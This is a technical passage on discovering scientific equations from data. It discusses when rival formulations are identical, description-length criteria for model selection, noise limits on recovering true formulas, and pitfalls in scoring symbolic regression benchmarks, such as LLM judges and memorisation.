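Some apparent rivals need no experiment because they do not disagree. Norton argues that if a short proof shows that two theories agree on everything observable, they may be one theory in two formulations. Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010) call this *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*.

Newtonian and Lagrangian mechanics are a familiar example. In Newton's formulation, gravity exerts a force mg on a falling ball of mass m, so m dv/dt = mg. Lagrange's formulation starts from the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, which for a ball that has fallen a distance s is

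L = mv²/2 + mgs.

Lagrange's formulation then requires that the rate of change of ∂L/∂v equal ∂L/∂s. Since ∂L/∂v = mv and ∂L/∂s = mg, the result is again m dv/dt = mg. The two formulations also agree for springs, planets and any other system whose forces come from a potential energy. If someone attaches a spring to the ball, Newton's formulation gains a force and Lagrange's gains an energy term, and both predict the same new motion. A program that returns L has therefore found the same law as one that returns the force.

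The agreement has limits. Air resistance does not come from a potential energy, so the usual Lagrangian method needs an extra term to include it. The claim that an L of this form governs all motion without the extra term is different from Newton's, and a falling feather would refute it.

A formulation can also contain parts that have no physical meaning. Adding 5v to a Lagrangian L changes ∂L/∂v by a constant, whose rate of change is zero, so the motion stays the same. If a program returned L with this extra term, the term would not be a discovery. Norton calls such parts superfluous structure and gives the example of the state of absolute rest in Newton's physics, which no observation could identify.

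Philosophers have not agreed on a formal rule for deciding when two theories are versions of the same one. Quine proposed that they are if reinterpreting the terms of one turns it into the other, but Magnus, in *Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals*, argues that this gives the wrong answer in important cases. A practical test for proposed mechanisms is whether an intervention or a new measurement would have a different outcome under each. The two chemistries are different mechanisms by this test, because an inhibitor that blocks A → 2B would affect them differently.

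Failing to think of such an experiment is weak evidence that none exists. Norton recalls that the physicist David Bohm compared a possible difference between his version of quantum mechanics and the standard one to the chance that a kettle on a fire will freeze. Physicists could once have dismissed the difference between classical thermodynamics and the molecular theory of heat in the same way. They later tested it on systems more suitable than kettles.

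### Will more data of the same kind settle it?

More data cannot distinguish two mechanisms that give every possible observation the same probability. Someone who initially thinks Mendel's rule is three times as likely as the coin-flip rival will still think so after counting six million offspring of hybrid crosses, because each seed is equally probable under both. McCormick proves this in general, and also proves that when two such mechanisms give different answers to a question, no method can do better than chance under both.

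McCormick grants that the objection is partly right, because a larger dataset often includes new conditions as well as more records. In the pea example, Mendel's rule predicts that 1,200 testcross offspring should divide into about 300 of each type. The rival predicts 675 round-yellow, 225 each of round-green and wrinkled-yellow, and 75 wrinkled-green. A few dozen testcross seeds would be stronger evidence than any number of seeds from the original cross, provided that the dataset records which seeds came from the testcross.

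Whether data are of the same kind can also depend on how the researcher summarises them. Suppose 10,000 molecules of A break up in each of many living cells, either through two separate reactions, A → 2B and A → 2C, or through a single reaction, A → B + C. The average amount of B per cell is 10,000 molecules in both cases, and measuring more cells only makes that average more precise. But with separate reactions, the amount of B varies from cell to cell by about 1%, and cells with more B have less C. With the single reaction, every cell has equal amounts of B and C. The measurements that could distinguish the two mechanisms may already exist, but averaging them across cells would hide the difference.

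## Choose among candidate equations when data are noisy and few

Noise makes it harder to choose among rival equations. Thousands of formulas may fit a noisy dataset about equally well, and a long enough formula fits better than the true one because it also fits the noise. For example, a polynomial with 100 coefficients can pass exactly through 100 points. A discovery program therefore needs a rule for weighing fit against complexity.

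Many programs list the most accurate formula at each level of complexity and choose the "elbow", the point where a little more complexity brings the biggest gain in accuracy. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, show how this rule of thumb can fail. They generated data from the number 31 plus noise, with 10 to 1,000 points and four noise levels. PySR, run with its default settings, chose a formula with a spurious relationship every time, because a constant is the simplest formula on the list and so can't be an elbow. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's own program, which uses probabilities instead, returned the constant every time.

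### Measure fit and complexity in the same unit

You can send someone a dataset by stating a formula and then listing the corrections that turn its predictions into the measurements. The message gets longer if the formula fits poorly and needs more correction, or if the formula is more complicated than necessary. The description length is the total length of this message in the most efficient code, and the preferred formula is the one that minimizes it.

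This rule is the same as choosing the most probable formula. The posterior, the probability of formula m given data D, is proportional to e^(−H), where H is the description length:

H(m) = −ln ∫ p(D|m, θ) p(θ|m) dθ − ln p(m).

Here θ stands for the formula's adjustable constants, and the prior p(m) is the formula's probability before anyone sees the data. The integral averages the fit over all plausible values of the constants. A formula with many constants usually fits well for only a small share of their values, which lowers the average.

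The integral is hard to compute, so most programs use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which gives

H(m) ≈ −ln L + ((k + 1)/2) ln N − ln p(m),

where L is the likelihood at the best-fitting constants, k is the number of constants and N is the number of data points. The extra 1 is for the size of the noise, which the program also estimates. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A formula that is 1 nat shorter is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable, and one that is 10 nats shorter is about 22,000 times as probable. With 100 points, an extra constant costs 2.3 nats, so it must reduce the mean squared error by at least 4.5% to be worth including.

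The approximation assumes that the likelihood has one sharp peak, which is untrue when the data leave some constants undetermined. It also ignores the range of values each constant could have taken. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023) point out in *Priors For Symbolic Regression* that this range affects the ranking. Making a constant's range ten times as wide adds 2.3 nats to the formula's description length, even though the formula fits the data exactly as before.

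BIC penalises constants but not operations, so only the prior can penalise a convoluted formula. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo use a prior that matches how often each operation, such as addition or sine, appears in a collection of real formulas. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) penalises a formula by j ln n nats, where j is the number of symbols it contains and n is the number of different symbols among them.

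### The noise level at which the true formula is lost

Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, tested when the true formula has the shortest description. They drew two formulas from the prior based on real formulas and generated data from each, using random values between −2 and 2 for the two inputs and adding Gaussian noise to the output. Each dataset had 25 to 400 points, and they generated 40 datasets for each noise level.

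For each dataset, a program called the Bayesian machine scientist searched for formulas by changing one piece at a time, visiting more probable formulas more often. The researchers counted the true formula as learnable from a dataset if the program found no formula with a shorter description than the true one.

With 100 points from the first formula, the true formula ranked first on every dataset until the noise reached about 0.6, in the units of the output. Above that level it failed to rank first on some datasets, and above 2 on nearly all. The formulas the program sampled also changed suddenly, from almost none being trivial (such as a constant) at noise below 2 to most being trivial or very simple above 3. For both formulas and every dataset size, the share of learnable datasets fell sharply at a certain noise level, which was higher for larger datasets.

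A contest between the true formula and a constant roughly predicts this level. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise and σ the standard deviation of the true function over the sampled inputs. The true formula has a mean squared error of s². The best constant is the function's average, which has a mean squared error of s² + σ². Suppose the true formula has k constants and costs Δ nats more than the constant under the prior. The two descriptions are equally long when

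(N/2) ln(1 + σ²/s²) = Δ + ((k − 1)/2) ln N.

The left side is what the true formula saves in corrections, and the right side is what it adds to the cost of stating the formula. Solving for s gives the noise limit:

s = σ / √(e^(2Δ/N) N^((k−1)/N) − 1).

Suppose a formula has 3 constants and a penalty 10 nats larger than that of the constant formula. With 100 points, the right side of the first equation is 10 + 4.6 = 14.6 nats. The quantity under the root is e^0.292 − 1 = 0.339, so the noise limit is about 1.7σ. With 400 points, the limit is about 3.5σ. Four times as much data therefore allows about twice as much noise, and at any fixed noise level the true formula scores better than the constant one once the dataset is large enough.

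This is an upper limit, because a third formula may beat the true one at a lower noise level. That happened in the experiment, where the true formula was losing before trivial formulas became common. Even so, the limit was close to the observed change for both formulas.

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues conclude that above the limit no method can recover the true formula from the data alone. But the limit depends on the prior through Δ, as the equation shows for a formula with 3 constants:

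| Extra cost of the true formula (Δ) | Noise limit, 100 points | Noise limit, 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 3.2σ | 5.7σ |
| 10 nats | 1.7σ | 3.5σ |
| 30 nats | 1.0σ | 2.3σ |

A physicist with independent reasons to expect a particular formula can give it a lower Δ. The physicist may then recognise that formula in data from which a program without that knowledge would return a constant.

### Why predictions stay good after the law is lost

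In the same experiment, the chosen formula predicted new data almost as well as the noise allowed, at both low and high noise. At high noise the program had chosen the wrong formula, but noise still caused nearly all the prediction error.

The loss is small, as the mean squared errors above show. If the true formula has a typical error of s, the constant's is √(s² + σ²). At the noise limit for 100 points, 1.7σ, the constant's error is 16% larger than the true formula's, and at a noise level of 5σ it is only 2% larger. Predictions were worst near the limit, where the program often chose a wrong formula and the noise was too small to hide the difference.

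Neural networks also predicted well at high noise. At low noise their errors stopped shrinking because the networks, unlike the true formula, could not interpolate perfectly between data points.

All the test data in this experiment came from the same input range as the training data, so a constant that gave good predictions between −2 and 2 could still give very bad ones at 10.

### How many recorded solutions a differential equation needs

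For differential equations, Pan and Bölcskei prove bounds on how many solutions a researcher must observe, each from a different starting state. For a linear system with d variables, d solutions are enough if their starting states are linearly independent. With fewer independent starting states, some pairs of linear laws cannot be told apart. As noted earlier, one solution is enough to identify almost every linear system, but d such solutions also identify the exceptions.

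The other class they study is much larger and contains every law whose rates of change vary from state to state no faster than a fixed limit, called a Lipschitz bound. To guarantee an error of at most about ε in the law, their method uses on the order of ε^(−2d) solutions, with measurements spaced about ε² apart in time. With three variables (d = 3), halving the error takes 64 times as many solutions and four times as many measurements of each. Pan and Bölcskei prove that this much data is enough, but not that it is necessary, and their simulations suggest that the bound on the amount of data could be improved.

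The requirement grows so quickly because two laws in this class can be identical except in one small region. If they differ by δ at some state, the region may be only about δ wide. A solution crosses it in a time proportional to δ, so the two solutions end up only about δ² apart. For the same reason, making the law ten times as accurate requires, in the worst case, measuring instruments a hundred times as accurate, while for linear laws ten times is enough. These bounds assume the worst possible measurement errors. Random errors partly average out, so real experiments may need less accuracy.

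Three solutions are enough to determine a linear law in three variables because the assumption of linearity already rules out every nonlinear law. A preference for simple formulas is also an assumption used in place of data.

### Is the simplest formula that fits likely to be true?

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo show that as the number of data points, N, grows, the probability that the formula with the shortest description is the true one approaches 1. The evidence from the fit grows in proportion to N while the prior stays fixed, so the choice of prior eventually stops mattering.

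The guarantee holds only if the true formula is among the candidates with a prior above zero, the noise has the assumed form, and the data can distinguish the true formula from its rivals. If the data can't distinguish them, the simplest one ranks first however many points we record, as the one-way wave equation did with the single soliton.

With a finite dataset, the prior can determine the result, and the prior depends on which operations the researcher lists. Under Desmond's rule, tan x has two distinct symbols and a description length of 2 ln 2 = 1.4 nats. If the list lacks tan, the program must write sin x/cos x, which has five symbols, four of them distinct, and a description length of 5 ln 4 = 6.9 nats. This makes the prior probability of the same function 256 times lower. The rule also gives sin x + sin y and sin(sin(x + y)) the same description length, although, as Bartlett and colleagues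 note, a physicist would expect sin x + sin y far more often.

Desmond's study of cosmic inflation, a proposed burst of expansion in the very early universe, shows how much the selected formula can depend on the selection rule. Only three measured numbers constrain the formula for the energy of the field that drove the expansion. Under the rule that penalizes symbols, the top-ranked formula was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), where φ is the strength of the field. Desmond considers it unlikely to come from a sensible physical theory. Under a prior trained on published theories of inflation, the top-ranked formula was θ₀(θ₁ + (log φ)²) with one list of operations and θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ) with another.

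Simplicity can also count against a well-supported law. The Friedmann equation of standard cosmology gives the universe's expansion rate H as

H² = H₀²(Ω_Λ + Ω_m(1 + z)³),

where H₀ is the present rate, Ω_Λ and Ω_m are the shares of dark energy and matter, and z measures how far back in time we are looking. Desmond searched every formula up to a set complexity. On 32 measurements based on the ages of galaxies, 38 formulas had shorter descriptions than the Friedmann equation. On 1,590 supernovae, 36 did, and the best of them, H² = θ(1 + z)^(1+z), came out 136 times as probable.

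Desmond does not conclude that the Friedmann equation is wrong. The supernova formula fits the data about equally well over their range and ranks higher because it is shorter. If matter makes up a third of the total energy density, both formulas start with the terms 1 + z + z² for small z, apart from a constant factor. But at z = 2, the Friedmann equation makes H² about 9.7 times its present value and the supernova formula makes it 27 times, so precise measurements there could distinguish them.

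Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many formulas and they can't all have the same probability. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo add that complex formulas vastly outnumber simple ones, so treating every formula as equally likely means assuming that the true one is probably complex. These are good reasons to assign very long formulas a low probability, but they don't tell us how to rank the short ones.

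The other defence is historical. *Uncovering the limits of model discovery*, a plain-language account of the noise experiment, argues that much of our knowledge has come from building simple mathematical models of observations, such as Kepler's laws and Newton's law of gravitation. This is a good reason to try simple formulas first, but it is weaker evidence that the simplest formula fitting a particular dataset is true, because we remember the simple laws that succeeded and forget most of those that failed.

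Noise also makes simple, accurate models easier to find. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noisy data usually allow many models of similar accuracy, and that a large set of good models is likely to include simple ones. A short formula that fits noisy data well is therefore unsurprising, whether or not the true law is short.

The preference for simplicity is best declared as an assumption. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo accept that their prior is in a sense arbitrary, but defend it as explicit and open to inspection. Anyone reporting a discovered law should state the prior and the operations allowed in the formulas, and whether the same formula wins when these change. This also applies to AI agents, including the one described in a later section that chose linear drag because it was simpler.

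### Report every formula near the optimum

A researcher can report all the formulas whose descriptions are nearly as short as the best one's. Statisticians call this a Rashomon set. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo write that when noise is low, all the formulas in the set resemble the true one, so the set adds little to the best formula alone. Near the noise limit, the set contains formulas that describe the data in quite different ways. They find that this seems to be usual with real data.

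Each formula's weight depends on how much longer its description is than the best formula's. A formula 1 nat longer is 37% as probable as the best, one 3 nats longer is 5% as probable, and one 7 nats longer is about 0.1% as probable. A cutoff of 5 nats keeps every formula at least 1/150 as probable as the best. A generous cutoff is safer because changing the prior can easily change a formula's description length by several nats.

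The features that the formulas share are often more informative than the top-ranked formula. If every formula in the set rises with temperature, the data support that trend even though they don't determine the equation. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) describes a related method of refitting the models to altered samples of the data and checking which features persist, such as which variables appear. It also describes a search for the two well-fitting models of a changing system whose predictions differ most, which shows where another measurement would help most.

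Candidate equations can agree with each other and still mislead. Desmond added up the probabilities of formulas relating the gravity of a galaxy's visible matter to the observed acceleration. Almost all the probability went to formulas in which the observed acceleration levels off to a constant where the visible matter's gravity is weak. This result does not count against MOND, a theory that changes the laws of motion or gravity instead of adding dark matter. It seemed to contradict MOND, but data simulated from a MOND formula gave the same result. Anyone can test a selection method this way, by simulating data from a favoured theory with realistic noise and checking whether the method recovers the theory.

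A set of candidate equations also contains only formulas that the program searched. Desmond gave six programs 100,000 noise-free points from a bell curve. Only two recovered the curve's formula, and only the exhaustive search found it in its simplest form. Exhaustive search misses no formula within its limits, but the version Desmond describes handles one input variable and formulas of up to about ten symbols.

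Established theory can narrow the set of candidate equations. *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes* presents a system that looks for formulas that fit the data and follow logically from known principles. The system assumes that those principles are consistent and completely explain the phenomenon, which is unlikely when the law is really new.

For prediction alone, a researcher can average the formulas, giving more weight to the more probable ones. When the true law may be missing from the set, King recommends choosing the weights by how well each formula predicts held-out data. King also recommends running a separate search for compact laws to test.

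King also warns that a high rank does not show whether any formula in the set is adequate. To check adequacy, a researcher can simulate new datasets from each formula and compare them with the real one. If the real errors rise and fall in a regular pattern over time and the simulated errors do not, every formula in the set is missing something, even if the best is a thousand times as probable as the next.

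## Read the scores of symbolic regression benchmarks

A symbolic regression benchmark is a set of formulas and data generated from them. A program receives the data and is scored on how often it recovers the formula. Because the formulas are known, researchers can check how often a formula that fits the data is also the one that generated it. On one widely used set of 129 problems, a simple program matched the data to within 1% on 78% of the problems but recovered the formula on only 20%. Better-known programs did worse on both measures.

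### What each score measures

Numerical accuracy is how closely a formula's predictions match held-out values. The traditional measure, R², is so lenient that good programs score almost the same. *SR-SCIENTIST* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025) tested three programs based on language models on the same 129 problems. Average R² ranged only from 0.991 to 0.998, but the share of problems on which the predictions came within 1% of the true values ranged from 12% to 49%. Many recent papers therefore report this share, often after discarding the worst 5% of the test points, which means a formula can be badly wrong at 25 of 500 points and still pass.

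Wrong formulas can also pass a 1% tolerance. *L2G-SR* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x − x³/6, which approximates sin x near zero. At x = 1 the two differ by less than 1%, but at x = 3 the sine is 0.14 and the approximation is −1.5.

A test outside the training range would expose that mistake, but it can miss others. *ERBench* gives the example of x² and x² + log x. At x = 100 the logarithm adds 4.6 to 10,000, less than 0.05%, so either formula would pass a test at large values. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that programs with higher accuracy outside the training range also recovered more formulas. That result compares the programs' average scores, so it doesn't show that a particular formula is right if it extrapolates well.

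Symbolic accuracy is the share of problems on which the returned formula is equivalent to the true one, usually ignoring fitted constants. It is the closest of the scores to measuring whether a program found the generating equation, but a formula that is nearly right counts as a failure.

Partial scores give that credit by treating formulas as trees, with an operation at each branching point and variables or numbers at the tips. The Jaccard index is the number of subexpressions that two formulas share, divided by the number that appear in either. If the true formula is (x + y) × z and the program returns (x + y) + z, they share four of six subexpressions, so the index is 0.67. Tree edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one tree into the other, which is one in this example.

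Neither number measures how much a mistake matters physically. In the version of tree edit distance that Huang and colleagues use, changing a numerical exponent doesn't count as an edit, so an inverse-cube law of gravity would match Newton's inverse-square law perfectly. But replacing sin x with cos x counts as an edit, although the two curves differ only by a sideways shift. Ignoring exponents is reasonable for guiding a search, since the program can refit them later, but it is a poor way to judge the final law.

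### How a benchmark decides that two formulas match

A program may return x(x + 1) when the true formula is x² + x, so comparing the text of the formulas is not enough. *ERBench*, for example, uses computer algebra to simplify the difference and the ratio of the two formulas, and accepts the answer if either is a constant. No algorithm can decide equivalence for all formulas, so the software may fail to simplify a correct answer and count it as wrong. The reported success rate is therefore a lower limit.

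The other option is to compare the formulas numerically at 1,000 random points. This gives an upper limit on how many match, because two different formulas can agree closely at all of the points. In a trial on the Feynman equations, both methods judged every pair correctly. The numerical method took 0.03 seconds per pair instead of 2.55, so the benchmark uses it. The trial was easy, though, because the wrong formulas had a variable x₀ replaced with x₀ + 1, which changes most formulas noticeably.

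Both methods count a law as recovered only if the formula found matches it up to an overall factor or a constant offset. If the true law is 3x² + x, then 6x² + 2x counts as a recovery, but 3.01x² + x does not. Noise shifts fitted constants slightly, so some of the formulas marked as failures on noisy data may have the right form.

LLM-SRBench instead ignores constants and uses a language model, GPT-4o, to decide whether a formula is right. GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 123 of 130 formulas, or 94.6%. But most formulas in these tests are wrong, so even a small tendency to accept wrong ones can distort the score. If 5% of a program's formulas are right, and GPT-4o accepts those plus 5% of the wrong ones, the reported score is nearly 10%, about twice the true one.

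Xia and colleagues used another model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge. It voted ten times on each formula, and people settled the split votes. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (Yao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used the same judge but counted every split vote as a failure. Of the 4,128 formulas from all its experiments, the judge unanimously accepted 445, unanimously rejected 2,870 and split on 813. The overall success rate could therefore range from 11%, if every split vote counts as a failure, to 30%, if every one counts as a success.

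Both groups asked the judge whether any values of the constants would make the returned formula equal to the true one. Zero is an allowed value, so a symbolic success of this kind means that the true law is a special case of the returned formula, which may have extra terms. For the falling ball, a program that returned dv/dt = a + bv²/s would pass whichever of the two rival laws was true. Setting b to zero gives the constant law, and setting a to zero and b to 1/2 gives the other.

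Some laws have no single standard form. A sphere of radius R satisfies x² + y² + z² = R², but two angles can describe it equally well. *SURFACEBENCH* (Kabra, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) therefore also compares the surfaces themselves, by sampling points from each and measuring the average and largest gaps between them. It first aligns the surfaces by shifting, rotating and rescaling them, so spheres of every size count as identical. On its 183 surfaces, exact recovery was about 4% for programs that use language models and 6% for the others.

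### From textbook formulas to new ones

The physics formulas that Udrescu and Tegmark collected for AI Feynman became the standard test. SRBench, released in 2021, combined them with equations for dynamical systems and compared many more programs. SRSD then gave the physics formulas more realistic constants and input ranges. These formulas are public, so developers can tune their programs to them, and language models may have memorised them. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) warns that high scores on SRBench and SRSD may partly reflect memorisation.

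Shojaee and colleagues asked a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to propose formulas for 100 Feynman problems and found signs that it was recalling the answers. The error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, whereas a real search would usually reduce it gradually.

LLM-SRBench is designed to make recall harder. One part, LSR-Transform, rearranges Feynman formulas. For example, the formula for an oscillator's energy, E = ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x², becomes a formula for its mass, m. The benchmark includes 111 of the 471 rearrangements produced. Most of the others were removed because they were much longer than the original formulas.

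A model that has memorised the energy formula can solve it for m with one line of algebra, so memorisation can still help. When GPT-4o-mini was given a description of each problem but no data, it got 7% of the rearranged formulas right, while the best program that had data got 31.5%. Xia and colleagues left these problems out of their tests because their own program reached a small error on nearly half of them in its first round, and they suspected memorisation. But a round could include up to 25 steps of analysing the data and testing formulas, so many of the problems may be easy.

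The other part, LSR-Synth, has 129 problems (128 in the original paper) from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. Each formula combines familiar terms with invented ones. For example, the formula for the rate of change of a substance A might include −kA, for ordinary decay, and kA²/(1 + βA⁴), which is not a standard term. GPT-4o proposed the terms, and a numerical solver confirmed that the combined equation had a solution. GPT-4o then judged whether the equation was new, and two experts reviewed its plausibility. None of the complete formulas is likely to be in a language model's training data.

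The 28.1% that Shojaee and colleagues give as the best symbolic accuracy on LSR-Synth is for materials science only. The best results were 25% in biology, 11% in chemistry and 10% in physics, and they came from different combinations of program and language model. In one of these programs, LLM-SR, a language model writes candidate formulas as code and an evolutionary search improves them. With GPT-4o-mini, LLM-SR averaged about 13.5% over all four fields.

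*ERBench* lets developers practise on 10,000 public formulas but keeps the 1,000 formulas in its official test secret. Developers download data for the secret formulas and submit their program's answers. Each download puts the problems, data points and variables in a new order. The website accepts one submission per download and returns only average scores.

With default settings, PySR recovered 29% of the secret formulas and another evolutionary program, gplearn, recovered 5%. Three other programs recovered almost none. On the public Feynman equations, PySR recovered nearly all formulas with one to three operations and failed on nearly all those with more than 13. A recovery rate therefore depends heavily on how many short formulas the benchmark contains.

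The input range also affects scores, especially for programs trained in advance on millions of example formulas. Three such programs could recover a law as simple as y = x² when the inputs resembled their training data, but their success rates fell sharply when the researchers shifted the inputs.

*ERBench* probably overstates how closely PySR's wrong formulas resemble the true ones. It concludes that they share half their parts with the true formulas, because PySR's average Jaccard index was 0.49. That average appears to include the 29% of problems that PySR solved. If the solved problems score 1, the unsolved ones average (0.49 − 0.29)/0.71, or about 0.28. Plain linear regression, which can only add up multiples of the variables, scored 0.25, so PySR's wrong formulas were hardly closer to the true ones than a linear fit.

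### Good fits, wrong formulas

The gap between fit and recovery is easiest to see on LSR-Synth, where several groups have tested programs on the same 129 problems. SR-Scientist, a language-model agent, writes code to analyse the data, tests formulas and revises them over many rounds. The fixed library, a simple program by Yao and colleagues, never receives the meaning of the variables.

| Program | Within 1% | Within 0.1% | Right formula |
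|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29.5% | 14.5% | 4.7% |
| LLM-SR | 41.1% | 18.1% | 5.4% |
| SR-Scientist | 63.6% | 49.4% | 7.8% |
| Fixed library | 77.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |

SR-Scientist's best scores for fit and recovery come from different language models. GPT-OSS-120B, which had the best fit, recovered the right formula on 7.0% of the problems, so at most about one in nine of its accurate formulas was right. For the fixed library, at most one in four accurate formulas was right.

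The symbolic scores also depend on very few successes: six problems for PySR (4.7%) and ten for SR-Scientist (7.8%). Their 95% intervals are roughly 2% to 10% and 4% to 14%, so chance could explain the order of the first three programs in the last column. The differences in fit are much larger.

Scores for the older programs have changed little since. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026), from October, reports a symbolic accuracy of 5.2% for PySR and 4.7% to 5.4% for LLM-SR. The LLM-SR figures are less than half the 13.5% average in the original benchmark paper, on almost the same problems. Xia and colleagues, whose LLM-SR figures are in the table, used different language models and a different judge. Either change could account for much of the drop, so comparing symbolic scores across papers requires checking both.

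In a small experiment, Yao and colleagues showed that a program can fit well even when it cannot find the law. They chose 15 problems whose formulas each depend on one special kind of function, such as an exponential or a logarithm, and removed that kind from the program's library. The program still came within 1% on 53% of the problems, compared with 63% with the full library.

A stricter test required the mean squared error to be less than a hundred-millionth of the data's variance, both inside and outside the training range. On this test, the success rate on the 15 problems fell from 20% with the full library to under 2% without the necessary functions. A very small error is therefore much better evidence that a formula is correct than a 1% match is.

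A near-perfect fit still does not prove that a formula is correct. Across all 129 problems, the fixed library passed the strict test 40% of the time but received symbolic credit only 20% of the time, so the judge denied credit to at least half of the near-perfect fits. Some of these were probably correct formulas in an unusual form, such as |v|ᵃ instead of vᵃ. Others may have been different formulas that match the true one at every point tested.

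### What the fixed library shows about language models

For each variable v, the library contains v, v², v³, sin(av), cos(av), e^(av), e^(−av), log(|v| + a), √|v| and |v|ᵃ, where a is an adjustable constant. If there are two or three variables, it also includes some of their products, making 30 or 60 terms in total. The program starts with a linear term for each variable. It then adds whichever term reduces the error most, refits all the constants, and repeats this up to five times or until the improvement becomes negligible. A version of SINDy that could not adjust the constants inside its terms still came within 1% on 56% of the problems, more than LLM-SR.

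Yao and colleagues then asked a language model to propose 14 terms for each problem. In one version the model received the real names of the variables and the scientific field, and in the other it received only anonymous labels. The same search then ran on different collections of terms:

| Terms available | Within 1% | Right formula |
|---|---|---|
| Full library | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| Language model, real names | 49.8% | 8.1% |
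| Language model, anonymous labels | 41.1% | 2.7% |
| Full library and language model, real names | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Powers and products only | 27.5% | 1.6% |
| Powers and products and language model, real names | 58.1% | 10.1% |

The language model proposed better terms when it knew what the variables meant, so it was using scientific knowledge. But adding its terms to the full library made no real difference. They helped a great deal only when the researchers had removed the library's exponentials, logarithms and sines.

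A benchmark can prevent recall without requiring much discovery. The complete formulas in LSR-Synth are new, so a model can't recall them, but their parts are mostly powers, ratios, exponentials and sines, which any standard library contains or can approximate. A high score shows that a program can select and combine familiar parts, not that a language model supplied knowledge that an ordinary search lacked. It is also weak evidence that the program could find laws that need an unfamiliar kind of term.

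LSR-Synth formulas are largely sums of terms, and the fixed-library program searches only for sums of terms, so it would probably do worse on deeply nested formulas. It may also benefit from the judge's rule about extra terms, because its formulas always start with a linear term for each variable. But counting split votes as failures lowered its score.

The language model's terms were also less redundant than the averages suggest. Yao and colleagues ran each problem four times, for a total of 516 runs. In 26 runs, the language model's terms led to the right formula and the library's did not, while the reverse happened in 86. The combined search missed the right formula in all 26 of those runs because it added terms one at a time and followed a different sequence of choices. A researcher who ran the two searches separately and kept both answers would have had the right formula among them in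 25% of the runs, instead of 20%.

Better evidence that a language model can contribute something new has to come from outside these benchmarks. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026) applied a program to genomic data as well as to LLM-SRBench. The program proposed a new link between chemical marks on DNA and pauses by the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, and a laboratory experiment later supported it.

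### Why a program misses the true formula

A low recovery rate can mean that the program searches badly, but it can also mean that the data were too noisy, covered too narrow a range or could not identify the formula. If the true formula is available, a reader can often tell a bad search from inadequate data by refitting the true formula's constants to the training data and comparing the result with the formula the program returned.

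| Cause of the miss | Comparison on the training data | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Weak search | the true formula fits clearly better, or equally well with fewer terms | a longer or different search |
| Noise | the returned formula is simpler and fits about as well | cleaner data or more points |
| Narrow input range | the two differ slightly, by less than the program's tolerance | a wider range |
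| Unidentifiable target | the two agree exactly, however precise the data | a different kind of data |

Weak search explains many of the misses on LSR-Synth. Yao and colleagues took 30 problems that an earlier run of the fixed library had failed to fit and gave them to an evolutionary program with a larger budget. It reached the required accuracy on 16 to 21 of them, depending on the run. They also tested whether the search had found accurate formulas that the final selection then rejected. On 24 biology problems, every selection rule they tried solved the same ten. Choosing candidates by their test results solved no more, so the search had not produced an accurate formula for the other 14.

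The LSR-Synth benchmark adds no noise to its data, so noise cannot explain the misses in the table. When Xia and colleagues added noise to the training data, every program became less accurate.

Data that cover a narrow range of inputs may not distinguish two formulas that differ only slightly over that range. Between 0 and 0.1, x − x³/6 differs from sin x by less than one part in a million, so most programs would accept either. Extending the inputs to 3 would make the difference obvious.

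Some LSR-Synth formulas may be impossible to identify from their data. The data for each chemistry, biology and physics problem follow one solution of the equation from time 0 to 60. The amount of a substance A is then a function of time, so a term in A and a term in t can describe the same change. The familiar terms for reaction rates include both −kA and −k e^(−ct). If A starts at 1 and decays at rate k, it equals e^(−kt), and the two terms are identical throughout the data when c = k. The benchmark's formulas have several terms, so exact matches are probably rare, but close ones may be common.

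The benchmark's test outside the training range would not detect the problem. For these three fields, the test uses the last tenth of the same solution, where two terms that matched exactly in the earlier data still match. Data from a second starting amount would separate them. If A starts at 2 instead of 1, its decay rate doubles under −kA but stays the same under −k e^(−kt). Shojaee and colleagues checked that each equation had a solution, was new and looked plausible, but these checks do not show that only one formula fits the data. Someone could run the feature-matrix check on all 129 problems and report the score separately for those that pass.

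Benchmarks seldom separate the causes of failure because the usual scoring only compares each answer with the true formula. To find the cause, researchers have to save the returned formulas, refit the true ones and often generate new data. Outsiders can't do this if the true formulas are kept secret. The next section covers tests in which the program chooses its own experiments, which removes some of the limits on the data.

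*ERBench* goes further than most benchmarks by providing public problems on which developers can vary the noise, the sample size and the spread of the inputs. It concludes from such tests on PySR that complexity is the main obstacle. Two things could explain this result. Long formulas are harder to find, and they are also more likely to contain a term that barely affects the data. A better search would not fix the second problem.

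### Check a reported recovery rate

1. Find out which score the rate refers to. R² and "within 1%" measure fit, even if the paper calls a good fit a solved problem or a discovered equation.
2. Read the rule for equivalence. Check whether the constants had to match, whether extra terms were allowed and how the researchers treated uncertain cases. Then read a few of the accepted formulas.
3. Convert percentages into numbers of problems. A lead of three points on 129 problems is about four formulas.
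4. Check that the best fit and the best recovery come from the same program, language model and settings.
5. Look for a control without data, which shows how much a language model could recall or guess, and for a simple baseline such as a fixed library.
6. Find the rate for problems like yours, with formulas of similar length and data with similar noise and input range. For data over time, the motion should be similar too, since many test systems are chaotic.
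7. Ask whether the data could identify the target formulas. If the paper does not say, run the feature-matrix check on a few problems.
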